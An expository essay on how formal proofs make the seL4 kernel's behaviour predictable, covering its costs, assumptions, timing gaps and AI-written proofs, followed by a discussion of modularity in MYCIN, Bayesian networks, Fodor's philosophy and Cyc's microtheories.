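One description *refines* another if the second allows everything the first can do. The queue-searching scheduler refines the one-line version because it switches only to a thread it has just found to be runnable, or to the idle thread. It never makes some of the choices the one-line version allows, but refinement doesn't require it to.

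To prove refinement for the whole kernel, the team defined a relation R between states of the code and states of the specification. For example, R connects the queues in memory with the specification's set of runnable threads. The team then had to show that each step of the code has a matching step in the specification:

```
specification:    σ  ------>  σ'
                  |           |
                  R           R
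                  |           |
code:             s  ------>  s'
```

If code state s and specification state σ are related and the code can go from s to s', then the specification must be able to go from σ to some σ' that is related to s'. The next step starts from a related pair again, so every run of the code, however long, matches a run that the specification allows. The team proved this in two stages, one relating the C code to the executable specification and the other relating the executable specification to the abstract one. In the model, ordinary programs can change their own memory in any way between kernel calls, so the proof covers malicious programs too.

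If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and every call to it returns. These are predictions about the kernel's properties, but Klein and colleagues also wrote that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". The abstract specification doesn't determine which thread the scheduler will run next, so predicting that requires the executable specification and the current contents of the queues.

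### Why one queue concerns the whole kernel

The scheduler above has to check each thread because waiting threads can still be in a queue. In the worst case, it has to remove every thread in the system from the queues before it finds one to run. The developers later redesigned the scheduler so that the queues contain only runnable threads.

"Every thread in a ready queue is runnable" then became an invariant. Someone had to prove that every operation in the kernel keeps the invariant true, even operations unrelated to scheduling, because C code can write to memory through a pointer, and a write to the wrong address could damage a queue. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that the redesign made small changes almost everywhere the kernel deals with the scheduler. Proving the redesign correct took nine person-months.

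Code may also have to break an invariant briefly. Adding a thread to a list whose links run in both directions means setting one link before the other, and any kernel code that ran in between would find a damaged list. Amazon's DNS race happened because one process acted between two steps of another. seL4's developers ruled out most such cases by verifying only a version that runs on a single processor core. They also kept interrupts (signals from devices) switched off while the kernel runs, except at a few points where the code checks for them.

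Invariants can also make a very small check sufficient. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the objects that were in it. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel relies instead on *capabilities*, which are records that give a program the right to use a particular object. The kernel keeps them in a tree, where the capabilities for all the objects in a block descend from the capability for the block itself. The kernel can therefore reuse the block if the block's capability has no children, which it checks with one pointer comparison.

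This works because of three invariants:

- Any object that refers to other objects has a capability somewhere.
- Any capability for an object in the block descends from the block's capability.
- If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x.

If the block's capability has no children, then no object in the block has a capability, so none of them refers to anything. An object that was referred to from elsewhere would contain a reference back, so nothing refers to these objects either, and the kernel can safely reuse the memory. Someone who read only the deletion routine could correctly say what the comparison does, but couldn't tell that deletion is safe. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another.

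### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues gave these sizes in 2009:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | 13,000 |
| C code | 8,700 |
| Proof from executable to abstract specification | 110,000 |
| Proof from C code to executable specification | 55,000 |

The whole proof, including its libraries and generated parts, came to 200,000 lines. It covers 7,500 lines of the C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. The rest of the C code starts the kernel.

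Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which nine went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. Of the 11 person-years specific to seL4, eight went into the stage between the two specifications, and about 80 per cent of that stage was work on invariants.

Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof reached it. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that somebody had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

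The work a later change requires depends less on its length than on how many invariants it affects. The developers needed a day to write a new call that performs a short series of existing calls, and less than a week to adjust the proof. Another change added capabilities that the kernel creates while delivering a message and deletes after one use. It affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to prove, because creating and deleting capabilities is safe only under many preconditions, and these now had to hold in many new places.

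Heiser writes that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. Verifying ten separate modules, each a tenth of the size, would then take 10 × (1/10)², or a tenth, of the effort of verifying one big module. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total. Splitting the code into modules also doesn't help much with seL4, because its functions depend heavily on one another. Its developers made the proof possible mainly by leaving things out of the kernel.

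### A correct kernel that never runs anything

The scheduler's one-line specification lets it switch to the idle thread at any time. A scheduler that always did so would meet this specification, but the computer would never run a program. So a proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes what people want. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

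Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's point that the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but they argue that the specification is much easier to examine. In the same notation, it is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts. Several kinds of error, such as following an invalid pointer, are also absent.

Heiser adds that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect, because their expectations are informal. But people can state some of those expectations exactly and prove them from the specification, as the seL4 team did for security.

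### Predicting what an unread program can't do

Suppose a drone runs a flight-control program and a camera program that receives data by radio. The engineers write a *policy* that lists what each program may do to the other's memory and objects. Under this policy, the camera program may not change the flight-control program's memory.

The team proved two theorems about such policies. *Integrity* means that when the kernel does something for a program, it changes only what the policy allows that program to change. *Authority confinement* means that no program ever gains a right that the policy doesn't list. Both hold at every step, so they hold for the whole run.

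An engineer can therefore predict that the camera program will never alter the flight controller's memory, without reading the camera program's code. The prediction still holds if an attacker replaces that code. This requires that the policy not let an untrusted program pass rights to another program or take complete control of it, and that the engineers start the system in a state that matches the policy. The theorem doesn't show that the flight controller flies well, or that it responds sensibly to messages the policy allows the camera program to send.

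Integrity and authority confinement took only 7.4 person-months to prove, because the team could work from the abstract specification. The refinement proof then extended the result to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that working directly from the code would have taken at least ten times as long.

Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. Each of its modules runs as a separate program, and most have fewer than 500 lines of code. Because the kernel enforces the modules' interfaces, engineers can verify each module in isolation. In an ordinary C program, a stray pointer in one module can overwrite another module's memory, so engineers would first have to rule out such writes.

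*Confidentiality*, which means that programs can't learn what they have no right to read, was harder to prove. Its proof has to compare two possible runs. If another program's secret were different, would the camera program notice anything? Refinement alone doesn't guarantee that it wouldn't. Klein and colleagues give the example of a specification that lets the variable `v1` become either 0 or 1. Suppose that `v2` belongs to another program and is secret. This code meets the specification:

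```
if v2: v1 = 0
else:  v1 = 1
```

Anyone who can read `v1` now knows whether `v2` is zero. To prevent this, the team had to remove from the specification every choice whose result a program could see. They also had to change the scheduler, which they had already proved met its specification, because its decisions could depend on what other programs were doing. Groups of programs now take turns in a fixed order. The work on confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, about half of it spent on these changes to the specification, the scheduler and the existing proofs.

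### What the proofs cover and assume

The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and *seL4 News*, together with Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, give the present coverage for particular configurations of the kernel:

| Processor type | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
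|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

The 2009 proof assumed that the *compiler*, the program that translates C into machine code, made no mistakes. A "yes" in the table's last column means that separate tools have checked the compiler's output. A version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each task can use now also has a proof that its code meets the specification, but only on RISC-V. The versions that run on several processor cores at once are still unverified.

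The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines, on Arm, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, and this has no effect on its own behaviour |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines put the kernel into a correct first state |
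| The kernel's view of its own memory | The team identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally |
| Devices that access memory directly | There are none, or they don't misbehave |
| Routes by which information can leak | The hardware model includes all of them |

The last assumption applies only to confidentiality. The Foundation knows it is false, because the model leaves out timing. The proofs also rely on the program that checked them and on the consistency of its logic, but the Foundation considers the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause trouble.

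Seven assumptions are far easier to review than thousands of lines of code. Ariane 5's engineers had no such list for their navigation unit.

### Spectre and the missing clock

In January 2018, researchers disclosed a group of processor flaws called Spectre. A fast processor often starts executing instructions before determining whether the program will reach them. If the program doesn't reach them, the processor discards the results, leaving the program's values the same as if those instructions had never run.

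The *instruction set*, the specification that hardware makers give to programmers, defines those values but intentionally leaves out how long instructions take. The discarded work can change what is in the processor's cache of recently used data, which affects how quickly later instructions run. A program that measured those differences could sometimes work out data that it wasn't allowed to read. The processors still computed every value correctly, and the boundary between programs held as its designers had specified it, but that specification didn't cover timing.

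seL4's confidentiality theorem has the same gap, and Klein and colleagues had pointed it out four years earlier. They wrote in 2014 that none of their formal models included time, so the theorem revealed very little about leaks through timing. They had separately calculated how long the kernel could take to respond to an interrupt. The calculated limit was 481 microseconds, and the longest delay they measured was 95. But a limit on the longest delay doesn't stop shorter delays from varying with a secret.

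Researchers are now trying to add *time protection* to seL4 and its proofs, so that one program's activity can't affect another's timing. The refinement proof doesn't automatically guarantee this. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, asks how to prove that a C program uses only certain memory addresses, given that a Haskell program with the same behaviour does. The question arises because two programs can produce the same results while touching different parts of memory, which can affect the cache.

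Software may not be enough to stop timing leaks, either. Sison (2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors in an earlier study had no instruction for clearing many of the internal records that affect timing. Some also had no way to turn off the features responsible, so no kernel could have closed every leak on those processors.

### Testing software that has a proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces does what the C program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it along with other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and compiled each one with several compilers. If the resulting programs gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong, so the team could find bugs without knowing the right answer beforehand.

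"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning. But CompCert's wrong code came from an unverified part that processes the C text before the proved part takes over. CompCert's model of a processor also left out the 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction, so CompCert put larger numbers there, and the next tool in the chain rejected them.

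The proved part of CompCert did very well. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes the testers as writing that CompCert had none of the kind of bug they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found no bugs in the rules the computers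 follow to stay in agreement, which were the main subject of the proofs.

seL4's record looks similar. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a case of verified code breaking its specification since the team finished the proof in 2009, despite hundreds of tests for every change and more than a decade of use. Its developers have found defects in every class of unverified code. The Foundation promotes seL4, so its account alone would be weaker evidence, but the outside testers of CompCert also found the faults around the proof and not in it.

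Faults in the parts of seL4 that the proofs leave out or assume to be correct can crash the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a fault that let a program with certain capabilities do this on x86 processors. The fault had been there since version 4, but it affected only configurations that use an unverified feature for running virtual machines. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a possible crash on 32-bit Arm, the processor type with the most complete set of proofs. The kernel could perform cache maintenance, which the proofs assume is done correctly, on memory that was no longer accessible at the expected address.

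### Proofs written by AI

People wrote most of seL4's proof by hand, and the seL4 Foundation still says verification takes more time than writing the software. AI can now do much of this work for some kinds of properties.

*Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, describes how Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had the AI model Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude began with the libraries' existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. It turned these tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, where other programs call into the libraries, would not cause failures under the stated conditions.

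The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They are about 180 million lines long, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. No person could review that much, but the proof checker Rocq, formerly called Coq, verified them.

Claude also found hundreds of hidden errors. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination ordinary fuzz tests would be unlikely to try. Another was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude corrected errors by itself and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

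This is a large change from 11 person-years for one kernel, but the results aren't equivalent. seL4's proof covers everything the kernel does, whereas a proof that an image decoder never crashes doesn't show that it produces the right picture. The newer proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs running in a simulated Linux environment. And since Claude wrote the specifications too, someone still has to judge whether they state the right conditions, which Rocq can't do.

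AI companies are also finding faults in code that existing proofs don't cover. Version 17.0.0 of seL4 fixes problems in unverified configurations and in unverified parts of verified ones. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that working out the right specification can be harder for an AI than reasoning from it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code of older versions of programs, such as the database SQLite, containing 21 known bugs. Each bug broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. The model found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule and then argue informally that the code obeyed it, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. These arguments were not machine-checked proofs, but a machine-checked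 proof also needs a rule to prove.

Newer models are better at finding bugs without being given the rules. By reviewing the code and testing their suspicions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of this, because recent models recognised most of the bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. Nine of the bugs were unfamiliar to every model, and Mythos 5.2 found five of those.

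## MYCIN and Cyc: keeping rules and facts apart inside a reasoner

The proof about seL4 stays valid whatever anyone learns later, as long as its assumptions are true. Conclusions about the wider world are rarely that secure. A doctor may suspect one infection on Monday and another on Tuesday because a new test result changes what Monday's results suggest. If a program reasons this way, someone can read all its rules and still not know how much a particular rule should count, because that depends on the other facts of the case.

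Researchers at Stanford University ran into this problem in the 1970s while building MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and blood infections. MYCIN asked the doctor questions about a patient and applied about 450 rules to the answers. One of the best known reads roughly like this:

```
IF    the organism is gram-positive
AND   it is round
AND   it grows in chains
THEN  there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is streptococcus
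```

Gram-positive bacteria keep the colour of a certain dye. The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. It isn't the probability of streptococcus, which also depends on how likely streptococcus was before the evidence.

When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combined them into x + y(1 − x). A second rule with a factor of 0.4 would raise 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.82. MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown unless its total was above 0.2. According to Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*, certainty factors became the standard way for rule-based programs to handle uncertainty.

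### Adding rules one at a time

The doctors who supplied MYCIN's knowledge couldn't list everything they knew, but they could state and criticise individual rules when they discussed difficult patients. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter in a 1984 book edited by MYCIN's developers Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, explains that this was a large part of the appeal of rules. The doctors also didn't need to think about the order of the rules.

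In the book's last chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, the developers recalled that they meant each rule to be a piece of knowledge that people could use, understand or change independently of the others. No rule called another by name, so MYCIN could keep running with the remaining rules if one was deleted. Deleting a function from an ordinary program will probably break the code that calls it.

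Some of the team had doubts. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter, reprints emails from 1976, when the doctor Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules. He gave many of them small certainty factors, such as 0.05 or 0.1, so that several weak signs together could pass the 0.2 cutoff. Two signs at 0.1 combine to make 0.19, just short of the cutoff, and a third raises the total to 0.27. His colleague Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without harming Yu's system. Yu replied that adding rules to MYCIN was already easy, and that the difficulty came when the system then started to recommend the wrong treatment.

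Bill Clancey, another member of the team, worked out what was wrong by writing three rules about whether it would rain:

```
A: IF the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain  THEN rain (0.1)
B: IF it is summer                             THEN rain (-0.9)
C: IF there are many clouds                    THEN rain (0.1)
```

Clancey thought each rule was right. In winter, clouds and a 20 per cent forecast are common and mean little. But he expected neither in summer, so he took them much more seriously when they did appear. MYCIN's formula couldn't allow for this. At the time, it combined the evidence for a conclusion, combined the evidence against it, and subtracted one total from the other:

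| Rules that apply | MYCIN's result | Clancey's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.21 |
| A, B and C | 0.19 − 0.9 = −0.71 | 0.5 |

With all three rules, MYCIN's result would have pointed fairly strongly to a dry day, when Clancey expected rain. The team later changed how the formula handled conflicting evidence, but the new version would have given −0.88, even further from his judgment.

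Clancey admitted he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". His remedy was to write a separate rule for any combination that meant something different from the sum of its parts, such as clouds in summer. This can take many rules. Twenty signs that may each be present or absent have more than a million combinations, and a doctor would have to consider which ones needed their own rule.

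### Burglars, earthquakes and an alarm

Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, showed that the trouble went beyond a few badly chosen rules. They pointed out that people used "modularity" for two different things. Rules have *syntactic modularity* if someone can add or delete one without editing the others, and *semantic modularity* if doing so leaves the others as true as before. MYCIN's rules were syntactically modular, and people assumed that they were semantically modular too.

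Deductive rules do have both. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, and nothing else that anyone learns about the lines can change this. For an uncertain rule to be equally independent, its certainty factor would have to stay the same whatever else the program knew. Heckerman and Horvitz wrote this condition as

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

Here H is the conclusion, E is the rule's evidence, e is any other evidence the program already has, and ∅ means no other evidence.

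They used a story by Kim and Pearl to show how this fails. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. As Holmes drives home, he hears about an earthquake on the radio and remembers that an earthquake set off the alarm last time.

Suppose a burglary and an earthquake are independent, each has a probability of 0.01, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. The probability that neither happens is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, so the alarm rings with probability 0.0199. Every burglary sets it off, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 0.50.

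If Holmes then learns there was an earthquake, the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary, because the earthquake would have set it off anyway. The probability of a burglary goes back to 0.01.

*Major Lessons from This Work* describes a certainty factor for positive evidence as roughly the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible. If Holmes knows nothing about an earthquake, the right factor for the rule "if the alarm rings, there has been a burglary" would be (0.50 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 0.50. If he knows there was an earthquake, the right factor is 0. The rule doesn't mention earthquakes, so nobody could learn from reading it that its factor depends on them. By contrast, "if the alarm rings, there has been a burglary or an earthquake" is a deductive rule in this example, and it holds whatever the radio reports.

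A programmer could change the first rule to "if the alarm rings and there was no earthquake". But then anyone who thought of another cause, such as a power cut, would have to change the burglary rule again. Rules about burglaries would have to list everything else that can set off an alarm.

Heckerman and Horvitz also showed that the condition fails in simpler cases. In one example, three urns look the same from outside. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, another only white balls and the third only black balls. Someone picks an urn at random, then draws balls from it one at a time, putting each one back. If the first ball is black, the urn is no more or less likely to be the mixed one, because the chance of drawing black is one half either way, so the observation should get a factor of 0. But if a white ball has already come out, a black ball proves that the urn is mixed and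 should get a factor of 1.

Drawing with replacement avoids the problem when there are only two urns. With three or more, "not the mixed urn" covers several possibilities, and each new ball changes which of them are still likely. Heckerman and Horvitz concluded that uncertain rules are almost never semantically modular when there are more than two competing explanations, as there were in MYCIN, which had a list of 120 organisms.

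### Why MYCIN gave good advice anyway

MYCIN's advice was still good. When specialists from outside Stanford judged recommendations for a set of difficult cases, they disagreed with MYCIN's no more often than with those of Stanford's infectious disease experts.

In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases through MYCIN after rounding all the certainty factors. When they allowed only 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1, along with the matching negative values, the recommended treatment changed in one case. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. A single drug often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could be somewhat wrong about the cause and still recommend the right treatment. Many of its conclusions also came from a single rule, so there was nothing to combine.

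The experiment tested only rounding, though. Clancey's rain example had a much larger error, which turned evidence for rain into evidence against it. MYCIN's developers also made some rules overlap on purpose, so that the program could still reach a conclusion if a test result was missing. They acknowledged that this conflicted with the formula's assumption that pieces of evidence are independent, and relied on doctors to notice when rules counted the same evidence twice.

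So the developers had good evidence for an outcome prediction, that MYCIN would usually recommend a reasonable treatment, but they had no property prediction. When asked whether they could prove its conclusions correct, they said no, because its rules of thumb came with no guarantees. They also declined to publish the rules for doctors and students to read, because the rules "make more sense in the context of use than they do in isolation". Clancey explained part of the reason in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. The rules left out the models of disease behind them and the strategy for applying them, which made the system harder to understand and change.

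### What Bayesian networks repair

Heckerman and Horvitz recommended replacing the rules with *influence diagrams*, which are close relatives of the *Bayesian networks* that Judea Pearl was developing. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each proposition to those it directly influences. Holmes's network looks like this:

```
burglary ----> alarm ----> phone call
                 ^
                 |
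            earthquake ----> radio report
```

Each proposition has a table with its probability for every combination of the propositions that point to it. The table for the alarm has four rows:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability that the alarm rings |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 0 |

These numbers give the probability of each effect given its causes, and they stay the same when Holmes hears about the earthquake on the radio. Applying the laws of probability to them gives a burglary a probability of 0.50 before he hears the report and 0.01 afterwards. Nobody has to write a rule about how earthquakes affect the evidence for burglaries.

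The network is also easier to change. Suppose Holmes remembers that it is 1 April and that he played a trick on his neighbour a year ago. Someone can add "April Fools' Day" with an arrow to "phone call" and need only revise the table for the phone call. Heckerman and Horvitz called this a weaker form of semantic modularity.

One drawback is the size of the tables. If ten things can set off the alarm, its table needs 2^10, or 1,024, rows, and if twenty can, it needs more than a million. A simplifying assumption, such as "the alarm rings if any of its causes occurs," can replace the whole table, but somebody has to check that it is true. Calculating the probabilities can also be slow. Cooper later proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

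Another drawback is that even leaving out an arrow makes an assumption about the world. Holmes's network has no arrow from "burglary" to "phone call", which means a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. Heckerman and Horvitz point out that this would be false if Holmes thought his neighbour might be the burglar.

Each table in a Bayesian network can therefore be checked separately. Someone can check the table for the alarm, for example, without knowing anything about the radio. But to predict the probability the network will give for a burglary, they need to know about every piece of evidence that the arrows connect to the burglary.

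### Fodor's argument and the frame problem

The person who draws a Bayesian network has to decide in advance which propositions directly affect which others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can do this for beliefs in general. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he accepted that perception and language work in modules. His main test for a module was *informational encapsulation*, which means that the module can't use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

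Fodor thought the systems that form beliefs and make decisions, which he called *central systems*, were different in two ways. First, any fact may turn out to be relevant to any other. He wrote that botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if only someone could think of how to connect them. In 2012 researchers found such a connection when they learned from the rings of Japanese cedars that a burst of cosmic radiation had reached the Earth in 774 or 775.

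Second, people judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe. When two theories explain the same observations, a scientist may prefer the one that makes the whole body of knowledge simpler. Nobody can judge how simple the whole is by looking at one part of it.

If Fodor was right, any partition inside a general reasoner will sometimes keep out a fact it needs. But without partitions, there are far too many combinations of facts to check. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and a conclusion may depend on three or more facts.

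Fodor connected this to the *frame problem*, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 when they were trying to represent actions in logic. If a robot moves a red block, the block is still red, but a program can't deduce this unless somebody has said so. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, somebody might have to write nearly 100,000 such statements. Logicians have since found compact ways to say that everything stays the same unless an action changes it. seL4's integrity theorem also states what stays the same, and it could be proved because seL4's specification lists everything that the kernel can change.

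In Fodor's harder version of the problem, a reasoner that learns something new has to work out which of its other beliefs to reconsider, without going through them all. The rule "assume that most things stay the same" helps only if one has already chosen which properties matter. Fodor invented the *fridgeon* to show this. Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes a property of every particle. A sensible reasoner ignores the property of being a fridgeon, but it needs some way to tell it apart from properties worth tracking.

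MYCIN's developers had avoided this problem by deciding beforehand what was relevant. For each thing MYCIN might need to work out, the program kept a list of the rules that could help and tried only those. The developers recommended this method for problems with a limited vocabulary, but even there a list could leave something out. McCarthy once mischievously told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb. MYCIN accepted this, although it had a rule that male patients aren't pregnant.

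### A mind made only of modules

Some philosophers and psychologists reject Fodor's division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that the mind is modular "through and through", including the systems responsible for thought, a view called *massive modularity*. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed this view in 1994 and himself called it an extremist thesis in *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001).

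*The Mind Almost Works That Way* sets out Fodor's objection that something has to send each problem to the right module. Suppose one module reasons about people and another about physical objects. A mechanism that sorts problems between them has to deal with both kinds, so it is less specialised than either module. There could instead be a separate sorting mechanism for each kind of problem, but then something must already have marked the problems so that each mechanism could recognise its own. The same question arises about whatever did the marking.

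In 2005 the anthropologist Clark Barrett answered that no sorting is necessary. An enzyme in a cell floats among thousands of kinds of molecule and acts only on those that fit it. Modules could similarly share one pool of information, each acting on whatever has the right form. However, this would also let information from anywhere reach a module if it happened to fit.

In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers replied to Fodor's main argument. He thinks Fodor made the problem look harder than it is by comparing human thought to science. Science is a public activity that relies on books and records, and scientific opinion may take years or even centuries to change. A person thinks privately, often without such aids, and reaches a conclusion within seconds or minutes. Nobody could consult all their beliefs in that time, so ordinary thinking must use only some of them.

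In later work, Carruthers distinguished two kinds of encapsulation. In the stronger kind, a system can never use a fixed body of information, as with the optical illusion. In the weaker kind, a system uses only a small amount of information each time, but that information could come from anywhere. He thinks the mind needs only the weaker kind, which simple rules of thumb for searching memory could provide.

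This is a good explanation of how people manage to think at all, but it is much less useful for predicting what a reasoner will conclude. Under the weaker kind of encapsulation, an observer knows that the reasoner will use only a few facts but not which ones, and so can't leave any out in advance. The stronger kind lets the observer permanently rule out the influence of certain facts.

Fodor also concluded, as Collins summarises in a review, that if much of thought depends on everything a person believes, then the theory that thinking is computation can be only part of the truth. This now looks too pessimistic, because language models are computer programs that can apply knowledge from almost any field to a question. But they weren't built by separating one field of knowledge from another, so their success doesn't count against Fodor's claim about such separation. The builders of Cyc did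 try to separate knowledge in this way.

### Cyc's microtheories

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984 to write down the common sense that books leave out because readers already have it. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts". By then, the project had taken 100 person-years of work, and people had written about a million such statements by hand, using about 100,000 basic concepts.

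At first, Cyc's statements all went into one large pool. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalls that it became harder and harder to fit every fact and rule into one "flat" world. In 1989, when Cyc had passed 100,000 rules, the team divided it into hundreds of contexts, also called *microtheories*.

One reason was that common sense is full of statements that contradict each other. Vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. Kahlert and Sullivan, in *Microtheories*, point out that a logical system containing both a statement and its opposite can prove anything. If vampires exist, then either vampires exist or the Moon is made of cheese. If vampires also don't exist, the Moon must be made of cheese. Putting the novel and the real world in separate microtheories keeps the two statements from being used in the same proof.

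A microtheory has two main parts, its contents and the assumptions they share. "You can usually see people's noses" belongs in a context that assumes there is enough light and the people involved can see, while "You can't see anything" belongs in one that assumes total darkness. Neither statement has to mention the light, because its context already includes an assumption about it.

Contexts let rules share assumptions, so no one has to add them to every rule that needs them. Like Clancey, Lenat used umbrellas as an example. He listed more than two dozen conditions for the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella," including that the person is going outdoors, has a free hand and owns an umbrella, that the wind isn't too strong, and that umbrellas have already been invented.

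Microtheories also let Cyc's builders drop certainty factors, which every statement originally had. Lenat wrote that people who use them end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly outweigh another. This becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's builders instead treated most statements as true by default, added statements such as "A is less likely than B" where necessary, and had the program compare the arguments for and against a conclusion.

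### Carrying a fact into another context

Reasoning often needs facts from more than one context. Cyc's builders used the term *lifting* for importing a statement from one context into another. The program has to add, as a condition, any assumption of the original context that the new one doesn't share. If P is true in a context that assumes A, the program can import only "if A, then P" into a context that doesn't assume A.

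Lenat's example is a context about infantry combat, which assumes that everyone it mentions is a soldier and, by default, a man. Suppose it contains the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". The rule has to change depending on where it goes:

| What the new context assumes about people | The rule after lifting |
|---|---|
| They are infantry soldiers and men | Almost everyone over 30 has a wife |
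| They are infantry soldiers | Almost every man over 30 has a wife |
| They are men | Almost every infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |
| Neither | Almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |

Importing is easiest from a general context into a more specific one. A context about baseball keeps the assumptions of the context about sport in general, so it can use the general statements unchanged unless it has a statement that overrides them. Doug Foxvog, who used to work on Cyc's structure, says that someone starting a project creates a context for it and chooses the general contexts it will inherit from. The project can also keep different customers' data in separate contexts that have no access to each other.

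In software terms, a microtheory's assumptions are the preconditions of everything in it. The Ariane 5 engineers reused a module without a record of the conditions it needed. Lifting would prevent this kind of mistake if someone had written the assumptions down.

### What the builders reported

Lenat reported in 1998 that lifting took so much computing that the team had only allowed trivial cases of it. Writing out a context's assumptions therefore brought little immediate benefit, and people rarely did it. Lenat also thought nobody could ever state all of them. People usually noticed a missing assumption only when Cyc gave a wrong answer, and he compared this to debugging a program.

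Separating knowledge into contexts also kept Cyc from using facts it needed. Suppose that one context contains "if P, then Q" and another contains P. Someone who asks about Q from a third context should learn that Q is true, but Cyc can't draw that conclusion unless it can import both statements into the third context.

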